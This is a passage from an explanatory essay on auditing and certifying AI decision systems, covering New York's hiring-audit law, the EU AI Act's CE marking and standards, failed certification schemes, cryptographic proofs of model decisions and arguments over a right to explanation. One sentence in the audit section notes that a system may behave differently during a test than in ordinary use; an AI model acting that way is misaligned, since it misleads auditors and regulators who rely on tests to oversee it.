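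Because the law requires a new audit every year, an auditor who reports bad results may lose a regular client. Three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", even when data on race or sex were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of that auditor failing a tool. Pressure from clients could explain this, but so could employers declining to post failures.

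Companies pay for their financial audits too, so payment does not by itself make an audit worthless. But in the United States, auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and obey statutory rules on conflicts of interest, as Casper and colleagues describe. New York's bias auditors have no comparable system. A city that wanted more independent audits could assign the auditor and bill the employer.

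Local Law 144 also does not hold auditors responsible for careless work. It imposes duties on employers and employment agencies, and the city does not license auditors, so it cannot punish them by withdrawing a licence. An employer fined because of a faulty audit could perhaps sue the auditor for breach of contract. A rejected applicant has no contract with the auditor, so would probably find it hard to win compensation.

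The auditor may also depend on the software vendor's cooperation. Most employers rent their software, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its system. Since the city regulates employers and not vendors, an auditor who wanted more than a table of results might have no way to make the vendor provide it.

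### Is the audited model the one in use?

Cen and Alur say one advantage of querying a system is that its answers show how it would behave in practice. This holds only if the company gives the auditor access to the same model, with the same settings, that it uses on real people. A system may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

Past results avoid part of this problem, because they come from decisions about real applicants. But vendors update their software, and New York's rules do not require employers to publish a version number. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024, they often could not tell whether a ratio had changed because of different software or different applicants.

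The results may also come from other employers' applicants. An employer that is new to a tool can rely on an audit based entirely on other companies' records, and one that has already used the tool only has to add its own data to the pooled records. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with seemingly identical results. Pooling is legal and may explain this, but someone applying to one of these companies can't tell how much of the audit concerns that company. Employers also set their own cut-offs, so the same tool can produce different ratios at different companies.

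An auditor with access to an employer's records can check whether the model she has been given is the one that made past decisions. She runs a random sample of past applications through it and compares the results with the recorded decisions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a mismatch shows that it is not the one that made those decisions. For a language model whose answers vary, she would have to run each application many times. If the results match, the model she was given agrees with the one the employer used on that sample, but the two could still differ on other applications. Showing that they are the same would require stronger evidence, such as a cryptographic proof.

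## What does a certificate tell regulators and affected people?

A certificate shows a regulator that somebody has checked a company, product or model against a stated standard, and it usually refers to a file of evidence. It gives the people affected by a decision much less information. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider usually does this check itself, so a credit-scoring or hiring tool can carry the CE mark without any outside examination. A cryptographic certificate can prove to a refused applicant that a particular secret model produced her score, but not that the model is any good.

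### A company, a product or a property of a model

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. A certification body inspects these arrangements and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. A company can follow careful procedures and still build an inaccurate model, so two certified companies can sell credit scores of very different quality.

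An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace the AI Act's conformity assessment, which concerns a single high-risk system. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the ISO standard did not fully match the Act, according to adamleonsmith's blog post on the European standards, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

The narrowest certificates cover one property of one model, for example that its selection rate for women is at least 80% of its rate for men, or that it produced a particular decision.

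### How a high-risk system gets its mark

Suppose a software company wants to sell the invented lender its scoring model once the rules for Annex III systems apply in December 2027. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act sets out what the company has to do:

1. It writes technical documentation, which includes its test results, the model's accuracy for particular groups and any potentially discriminatory effects.
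2. It writes instructions for the lender.
3. It carries out the conformity assessment.
4. It signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and attaches the CE mark.
5. It registers the system in an EU database.

The company must keep the documentation for authorities for ten years. If it later changes the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and the instructions to state how accurate it is and what is likely to make it less accurate. The company must also describe the system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". A company that sells a black box without an explanation tool could argue that it has no explanatory ability to describe.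 It would still have to show that the lender's staff can interpret a score of 0.60.

The lender might learn from good instructions that recent credit applications count more heavily against people who have missed a payment. It could use this when it answers the applicant, who has no right of her own under Article 13.

### Who does the checking?

Annex III covers eight areas, and biometrics is the only one in which an outside body may have to assess the system. In the other seven, which include employment and credit, the provider assesses its own system. It checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation it wrote, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law.

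For biometric systems such as facial recognition, the outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for this work. A provider that fully applies the relevant EU standards may assess itself instead. Those standards are mostly unfinished, so a provider seeking an assessment today would need a notified body.

A notified body has much better access than the auditors of New York's hiring software. It can examine the training and test data and run its own tests. It can also inspect the trained model, but only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. Its certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years.

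The CE mark shows which assessment route the provider took. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters CE. A credit-scoring system will normally carry the mark without a number. The provider's declaration still has legal force, because the provider accepts responsibility for compliance, and an authority that finds a fault can order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it from the market.

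### What can the public and the authorities see?

The database will be open to everyone, with some exceptions. Providers must enter each system's purpose, a basic description of the data it uses and its "operating logic", a copy of the declaration, and the instructions for use. The applicant could therefore read the accuracy figures the software company gave the lender. But she would already have to know which product the lender uses, because private deployers do not have to register.

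Public bodies do have to register their use of a system in the database, with a summary of their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. If Rotterdam introduced a new model to choose welfare recipients for investigation, residents could probably find it there. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so people facing deportation will find less in the database than people refused a loan.

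Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, can demand the full documentation and the training and testing data. They can also obtain source code on a reasoned request. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

Article 77 also gives access to documentation to authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. The original Act let them request it directly. Since the 2026 amendment, they must go through the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if it does not already have them. An equality body that suspects that a credit-scoring system discriminates against women would therefore ask the financial supervisor for the documents. If they do not show whether the system discriminates, the equality body can ask the supervisor to organise a test of it.

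The amendment saves companies from answering several authorities separately. It also makes the equality body dependent on a supervisor whose main concern may be the bank's solvency. Both authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, so an applicant who complains may learn the result without seeing the evidence.

### The presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission requested and whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider may use other methods but must then show that they are good enough.

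The standards are late. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (updated October 2026). The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. To speed up the work, they decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version.

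By October 2026 one harmonised standard existed, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows the standards on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight still under development.

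The finished standard covers only a small part of the Act. The consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), would create a presumption only for the articles on quality management and monitoring after sale, and for one sentence on technical documentation. It leaves out Article 13 on transparency and Article 15 on accuracy, so a provider that follows the standard fully can expect no presumption that its model is accurate or that a deployer can interpret it. The standard matters even less for banks that build their own models, because the Act lets them meet most of the quality management duty through existing banking rules.

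In practice, committees of experts will decide much of what "sufficiently transparent" means, and outsiders have had trouble finding out who those experts are. According to the European Ombudsman's case file, a complainant asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of a working group. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more open.

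### Do the standards require explanations?

The standards mostly concern explanations for deployers. The quality management draft requires documentation for auditors and authorities, and clear instructions for deployers. Its clauses on instructions and communication do not require anyone to explain an individual output to the person affected. Providers "should consider" consulting affected people about fundamental rights. Where applicable, the instructions must also help deployers give those people a chance to report problems, but neither measure would tell the applicant why she was refused.

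The German edition of the draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause on helping "designated persons" to interpret outputs and another on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The designated persons are presumably the staff who supervise the system. For the transparency draft, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the main audience as organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, likewise describes explainability as making a system's logic understandable to deployers.

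This division follows from the Act, since Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer. But if the transparency standard does not require a provider to supply reasons for individual outputs, a lender that follows the instructions may still be unable to explain the decision to the applicant.

It is also unclear how anyone would certify an explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues noted that the draft Act gave little guidance on certifying algorithmic transparency. They asked whether a provider whose system works properly has still failed in its duties if it chose an unsuitable method to explain the system. A provider that uses LIME could face this question.

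### Transparency for whom?

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object to this approach. They distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders see documents and data, from communication, in which the organisation describes what it keeps hidden. They argue that the draft AI Act relied mostly on communication, and on limited disclosure to a closed circle of firms and authorities bound by secrecy. The organisation under scrutiny then controls the account, and nobody outside can check it. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which victims who challenged the tax authority's algorithm were told that officials could not access its inputs.

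The final Act added a right to explanation, which addresses part of this criticism. But the most useful documents, those on testing and training data, still go only to authorities and notified bodies.

Defenders of the Act can reply that expert oversight protects people who would never read an explanation, just as aircraft testing protects passengers who never read the test reports. An equality body with access to thousands of decisions can find discrimination that no single applicant could detect, and its findings help people who never complained. This is a good argument for giving experts more access than the public.

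The reply is a weaker argument for denying everyone else access. Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens won't understand raw documents, but point out that journalists, lawyers and campaign groups can examine them on citizens' behalf and report problems. The reply also assumes that the experts actually examine the documents.

### When the seal was a bad sign

In the 2000s, many websites paid a company called TRUSTe for the right to display its privacy seal. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using independent safety tests that looked for problems such as spam and unwanted software. The tests rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

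Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious site gains a lot, so dubious sites are keener to apply. Unless the certifier checks carefully and turns them away, the seal marks the sites that most needed to look respectable. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. The safety tests did not measure exactly what the seal certified, which was mainly a proper privacy policy, but many visitors probably took the seal as a sign that the site was safe.

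In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review of certified companies more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is closer to the AI Act, because it involved the CE mark and a notified body. PIP made breast implants, and the notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The documents described medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It did not examine the implants or the business records that might have revealed the purchases of industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide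 had received PIP implants.

A German patient sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland. The CJEU ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although it had to act on evidence of a fault. The patient lost her case in Germany, but a French appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence in 2021. Whether victims could recover money from the certifier therefore depended partly on where they sued.

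Defenders of expert oversight can point to the public inspectors who uncovered the fraud while following up complaints. The certifier missed it because it relied on documents. An assessor of an AI system would make the same mistake by reading about one model while the company uses another.

### When outside checks have worked

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how to get more honest results. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories. They

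- assigned auditors to factories at random,
- paid them a fixed fee from a central fund,
- measured the pollution again at a sample of factories, and
- in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings wrongly showed that a factory met the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

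Edelman's results point the same way. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did not show the same pattern as TRUSTe.

The AI Act meets few of these conditions. The provider usually chooses its notified body. Notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they refuse, which makes it harder for providers to shop around. They must also carry out regular audits, but the Act's rules for those audits do not mention surprise visits. EU rules adopted after the PIP scandal require surprise visits for medical devices at least once every five years. Most credit and hiring systems will not have an outside assessor, so the main protection will be the chance that an authority inspects them later.

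Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI system's transparency. A second auditor can measure emissions from the same chimney, and a second assessor could recalculate a credit model's accuracy from the repayment records. But two assessors could easily disagree about whether the model's output is "sufficiently transparent", and a regulator would have no measurement to show which of them had been careless.

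### Proving that a secret model made the decision

Cryptography provides a certificate that does not depend on an assessor's honesty. In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed such certificates for automated decisions. They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an organisation to account. Their first aim is what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the organisation fixes its rule before it sees the cases and applies the same rule to everyone.

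The invented lender could do this with its points score:

1. Before it accepts applications, it saves the model m in a file, adds a long random number r, and calculates c = H(m, r). H is a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short code. The lender publishes c, which is called a commitment.
2. It runs the model on the applicant's features x and gets the decision y.
3. It sends her x, y and a proof that it knows an m and an r for which H(m, r) = c and m(x) = y.
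4. Software on her phone checks the proof against c, x and y.

The lender can't change the model afterwards without detection, because nobody knows how to find two files with the same code. The random number r keeps the model secret. A points score made of five whole numbers from 0 to 100 has only about 10.5 billion possible versions, so without r, anyone with a good graphics card could calculate the codes for every version in seconds and see which one matches.

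The proof in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the applicant that the statement is true without revealing m or r. To create it, a program breaks the calculation into small equations, such as 94 − 5 − 18 − 10 = 61. To prove that 61 is below the threshold of 78, the program shows that 77 − 61 = 16 is not negative. It writes 16 in binary as 0010000 and proves that each digit b satisfies b × b = b, which is true only of 0 and 1.

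The program then combines all the equations into one equation between two polynomials, which are identical only if every step is correct. The lender must commit to these polynomials before a random number determines the point at which the software compares them. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at one million points at most. There are typically about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, so a false calculation has less than a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing this check. Extra random values prevent the comparison from revealing anything about the model.

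The same method can prove that a model meets a fairness condition. The employer in the earlier audit example selected 42 of 100 applicants from one group and 200 of 400 from another. An impact ratio of at least 0.8 means that

5 × 42 × 400 ≥ 4 × 200 × 100, or 84,000 ≥ 80,000.

The employer can prove that the counts come from running its committed model on a committed list of applicants, while keeping both secret. But it could commit to a convenient list, so somebody still has to check that the applicants are real and that none are missing.

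*FairProof* (2024) certifies, for one applicant at a time, how far another person can differ from that applicant, including in characteristics such as sex, and still be guaranteed the same decision.

### What does a proof cost?

Proofs are now practical for models that use tables of data. *ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav, Evan Monroe Laufer and colleagues, lets a lender prove that it calculated a LIME-style explanation correctly from its committed model. For small neural networks, creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. This would stop a lender from running the program repeatedly and sending only the explanation it likes best. The explanation would still be a LIME formula that imitates the model, with all the weaknesses of an imitation.

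Large language models take far longer to prove. *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *zkPyTorch* (2025) took 2.2 seconds for a standard image classifier, and 150 seconds for each token, or word fragment, from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that rate, proving a written refusal of 300 tokens would take about 12.5 hours. An employer could produce such proofs for a few disputed cases, but not for every CV.

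Most of these systems also require whole-number arithmetic, so the lender has to round the model's weights first. Rounding can change a decision close to the threshold. The lender therefore has to use the rounded model for its real decisions, or the proof will describe a slightly different model from the one in use.

A commitment without a proof takes almost no work. The lender publishes c and keeps the file. If the applicant sues, the lender shows the model to the judge or an expert, who recalculates c and runs the model on her data. This fits the secrecy procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet*, which lets a court see material withheld from the customer. The credit bureau in that case could not have matched both of its conflicting scores to the same committed model and data.

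### What the proof leaves out

A lender could commit to a model that refuses everyone born on a Tuesday, and prove that it applied the model to each applicant. The proof would show that the lender followed its rule, not that the rule is accurate, lawful or sensible. Kroll and colleagues recognise this, and would leave the choice of rule to legislators, courts and oversight bodies. They would use cryptography to make sure that the rule those bodies approved is the one in use.

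A fairness proof goes further, but someone still has to choose the fairness condition. A condition based on an impact ratio, for example, does not account for whether applicants were qualified.

The proof is also unnecessary if the model is public. SCHUFA's customers can add up the points for its twelve criteria themselves, and they can see and criticise the rule. A lender that can publish its model gives people more by doing so than by sending them proofs.

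### What can a refused applicant learn?

| Certificate | Who checks? | What the applicant can learn | What she can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The company has procedures for managing AI | Anything about the model's quality |
| CE mark without a number | The provider | The provider accepts legal responsibility, and the database gives the system's general logic and stated accuracy | Whether any outsider agrees, or why the lender refused her |
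| CE mark with a number | A notified body | An outside body was also responsible for the assessment | Why the system produced its output about her |
| Cryptographic proof of a decision | Anyone with the software | The committed model produced this decision from these features | Whether the features are true or the model is any good |

If the lender's file wrongly records a missed payment, all four certificates can still be valid. Only the cryptographic proof would help the applicant discover the mistake, because she can't check the proof without the list of features the lender used. She could also get that list by requesting her data under Article 15 of the GDPR.

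## If a model is accurate and audited, are reasons still owed?

An organisation may still owe people reasons when its model is accurate and has passed an audit, depending on what the model decides. A patient can reasonably accept a scan reading from a well-tested model that nobody can explain, because a biopsy will soon show whether the reading was right. A person refused benefits has a stronger claim to reasons, because without them she can't tell whether the agency applied the rules correctly. People also disagree about what counts as a reason. Some want an account of what led to the decision, while others want a justification, meaning the considerations that support the decision, whether or not they led to it.

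### The comparison with medicines

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medical AI doesn't have to be explainable, because medicine has long used treatments that doctors couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers found out how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises London's argument that, where doctors know little about the causes of a disease, choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable harms patients, who go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests.

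A convincing explanation can also be false. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after less drastic operations.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) makes a similar comparison with paracetamol. It adds that people trust a drug largely because of the trials and the regulator behind it, and would stop trusting it if they thought the regulator didn't care about safety. The comparison with AI is weaker here because a drug company can't approve its own medicine, while under the AI Act the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system usually assesses it itself. Patients can also refuse a drug, but benefits claimants can't opt out of the agency's model.

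Some defenders of black boxes call the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Designers have to consider this preference because an accurate model can't help patients if doctors ignore it.

### Validation as a substitute

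Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should rely more on validation, meaning tests of whether a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They want independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after they go into use. Testers can do this even if nobody can follow the system's calculation, and validation avoids one danger of explanations, which can make people trust bad advice.

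They would accept a reliable but opaque system if explaining it would be too burdensome. But they warn that developers must not use validation as an excuse for opacity and should still provide explanations where the burden is reasonable. For systems that are both opaque and unreliable, they consider a ban.

Validation and audits protect people on average. If a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year with a model that is right 97% of the time, 3,000 people get a wrong decision, and the validation report doesn't identify them. A claimant who is told why she was refused has a chance of noticing that she is one of them.

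Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg are more sceptical in their 2025 paper *No right to an explanation*. According to MINT Research's summary (2025), they accept that explanations are sometimes useful, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Limiting the right to people who receive an unfavourable decision would meet part of this objection, because most of the 100,000 claimants would never need it.

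### The charge of a double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argue that critics hold AI to a higher standard than they hold people, whose accounts of their own decisions are also unreliable. Psychologists have good evidence that these accounts are unreliable. In one kind of experiment, they ask people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swap the photographs, and then ask them to explain their choice. Most people don't notice the swap and give reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

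This is a good argument against demanding a complete causal account from a machine when no caseworker could give one, but it doesn't show that reasons may be withheld in either case. A caseworker is usually required to state the rule and the facts she relied on, and an agency can owe the same when it uses a model.

The reasons people give can also influence their later decisions, even when those reasons are made up. When people in the photograph experiments chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. A caseworker who says she refused a claim because of the claimant's savings will face criticism if she approves the next claimant with the same savings. An explanation from a program like LIME has no such effect, because the model does not use it when making its next decision. An agency can make up for this only by checking later decisions against the reasons it has given.

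### Informed self-advocacy

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and he is dead a year later without having learned it. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses his story to describe what people lose when they don't know the rules. She calls it informed self-advocacy, a set of abilities that let people

- represent their interests and values to those who make the rules,
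- plan ahead so that they comply with the rules or qualify for something they want, and
- hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. She thinks self-advocacy is important enough in institutions where some people have power over others who can't realistically stay away, including private companies that control things people need, such as jobs. A chess club that used a black box to pick its team would probably not meet this condition.

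Her argument applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy, so it doesn't hold AI to a double standard. She thinks people should get the rules behind a decision, the reasons for those rules, and causal explanations of how the system treats people in general, which experts would provide free of charge. She doesn't ask for a full account of each output. The hypothetical lender would have to explain why it counts recent credit applications at all, which a list of Shapley values wouldn't show.

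Other arguments for giving reasons concern fair procedure. Buijsman quotes Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who hold that defendants must have a chance to be heard even if the court would reach the right result without it. On this view, a court wrongs even a guilty man if it convicts him without letting him speak.

An agency might reply that it can respect people by publishing the model's purpose, accuracy and known biases. Buijsman agrees that this helps people object to the system as a whole. But a system can be acceptable overall and still be wrong about one claimant, and she can't dispute the reasoning in her own case if she doesn't know it.

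### Accurate models and worse decisions

The case for relying on accuracy assumes that a better model leads to better decisions, but Buijsman cites experiments where it didn't. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the model disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those given an 85% accurate model did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, and put in less effort.

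Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people decide when to follow a model, but the evidence for this is thin. He acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation have rarely helped, and points to a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the answers easy to check. Someone who cares only about outcomes could instead conclude from the hotel reviews that the model should decide alone, since that would raise accuracy to 86%. Buijsman concedes that there is no argument from outcomes against an opaque system if it produces better results.

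He proposes changing the model's role so that the organisation can explain its decisions without having to explain the model. In his example, a health insurer automatically pays claims that its model scores high enough. An employee evaluates the rest without any help from the model, so she can tell anyone she refuses why she did so.

A benefits agency could copy this, with two precautions. First, the caseworker would know that the model had not approved any of the claims she saw, and might start out suspicious, so the agency could mix in some claims that the model would have approved, without telling her which. Second, the agency may later demand its money back on an approved claim. The claimant then needs reasons as much as someone whose claim was refused, although Buijsman says that approved claims need no contestation.

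### A justification instead of a causal account

Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reasons. A motivating reason moves someone to act, and a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he thinks he may have a contagious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. That motivating reason explains why he donated. But his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk, so he had no good normative reason to donate.

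According to Babic and colleagues, methods like LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. They think that even if these methods worked, people affected by decisions would need normative reasons instead. Suppose a model places a patient low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would compare the patient's need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life with those of other patients. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race, whatever the consequences.

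A model's decisions can be wrong even when people understand how it works. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair organ-allocation model with an indefensible rule that lowers people's chances if they drive a red sports car.

Górski reaches a similar conclusion about credit. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when a lender formally complies with a duty to explain but the customer learns nothing she can use. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (the arguments that support it). Nobody expects a judge to describe her brain activity while deciding a case, but she can't justify a ruling just by writing that an expert witness has decided. Górski thinks a bank likewise shouldn't be able to justify a credit decision just by citing a score.

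He wants the lender to set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision. For the invented applicant, "missed payment: −0.18" would not be enough. The lender would have to say which payment it meant, why missed payments are relevant to this loan, and which term of its lending policy led to the refusal, each of which she could dispute.

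### What stops the decider from inventing a justification?

A lender could refuse someone for a bad reason and then look for a good one. Babic and colleagues accept that people often justify decisions after making them, and don't consider this a fault in itself. They compare it to an appeal, in which the higher court reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and doesn't investigate what actually led her to her decision.

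Babic and colleagues rely on scrutiny to expose bad justifications. If a hospital says it treats the sickest flu patients first, others can compare this with whom it actually treated. If the hospital refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones, others can ask whether its tests miss illness in Black patients. A hospital that switches from treating the sickest to treating the poorest should admit the change and defend it. Babic and colleagues recognise that a justification can also serve only to placate people, and say this would be a bad reason to require one.

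This kind of scrutiny works better on a pattern of decisions than on a single one. In the loan test described earlier, where only a sentence about religion differed, a language model cited the debt ratio, which is a good normative reason for a refusal. A reviewer who saw only that file would probably accept it, so auditors have to compare the stated reasons across many files.

The comparison with appeals has an exception that Babic and colleagues mention only in a footnote. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter, however good her written reasons were. Discrimination is a similar but far more common exception. A lender that refuses an applicant because of her religion acts unlawfully, even if her debts would also have justified a refusal. Motivating reasons therefore still matter wherever the law forbids certain motives.

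Another safeguard is to hold the decision-maker to the reasons it gave. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have judged a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency stated at the time. An agency that knows it can't substitute a better reason later has less to gain from inventing one now. Buijsman's insurer goes further, because the employee who gives the reasons also made the decision.

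Current law wouldn't let a lender offer only a justification. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and Regulation B requires reasons based on the factors actually considered. Górski's proposal works best alongside these duties. Without them, a lender could replace a technical explanation the customer can't use with one that is readable but false.

### A scan and a refusal of benefits

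Suppose a model that has done well in large trials flags a woman's mammogram. Buijsman describes a Swedish study of a screening procedure in which one radiologist and one model read each scan independently, and either can send the patient for further tests. If each finds 80 of 100 cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4. They also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, together they flag nearly 10%. (These figures are invented, and in practice the misses would overlap.)

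All three positions lead to roughly the same answer here. London's argument supports using the model. To decide whether to have a biopsy, the patient needs to know how likely cancer is after such a result and what the biopsy involves, but not how the model processed the pixels. Her doctor can justify the biopsy by the model's record. If the biopsy finds cancer, the diagnosis then rests on the tissue rather than the model. A woman wrongly told that her scan is clear is worse off, because it may be years before anyone discovers the mistake. An explanation from an opaque model probably wouldn't help her either, so she depends on careful validation and regular screening.

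Suppose an agency refuses a woman housing benefit because its records show savings above the limit, but some of the money belongs to her sister. A letter saying that the system is 97% accurate gives her no way to find the mistake. If the letter states the limit and the amount on record, she can send bank statements and have the refusal reversed.

A justification would help her just as much if it mentioned the savings. But an official who wrote one after the decision might cite only a missing form, and the agency would refuse her again once she sent the form, as in the public housing example. She needs to know every ground the agency relies on, and she needs a guarantee that it won't add new ones after she has answered them.

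### Which differences matter?

A biopsy can show that a scan was misread, but no similar test can show whether someone is entitled to housing benefit, because officials decide that by applying rules to facts. When a developer reports that a benefits model is 97% accurate, the figure may only mean that the model agrees with past officials, including their mistakes. Lenders can check only some of their decisions, because they learn whether the people they approved repay but never whether the people they refused would have repaid.

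It also matters whether the person could have acted otherwise. A claimant can report a change in her income or keep her sister's money in a separate account, but only if she knows the rules in time. This is the forward-looking part of Vredenburgh's argument, and it has little force for the scan, because patients don't get tumours by breaking a hospital's rules. But a person can be owed reasons even if she couldn't have acted otherwise. Someone refused because of her race, for example, has every right to know that.

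Public power also matters to whether reasons are owed. A patient can decline the biopsy or get a second opinion at another hospital, but a claimant has no other agency to apply to if the benefits agency withholds money to which the law entitles her. A private lender usually has less power than the agency, but the difference shrinks if most lenders buy the same credit score.

These differences don't simply separate medicine from administration. Some countries X-ray the teeth or wrists of young asylum seekers to estimate their age. A model that read these images would do much the same technical job as one that reads mammograms. But usually no later test reveals the person's true age, and the state may use the estimate to deny her the protection it gives to children. She couldn't have changed her bones, but she still has a strong claim to know the estimate, its margin of error and how officials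 weighed it against her documents, however well the model performed in trials.
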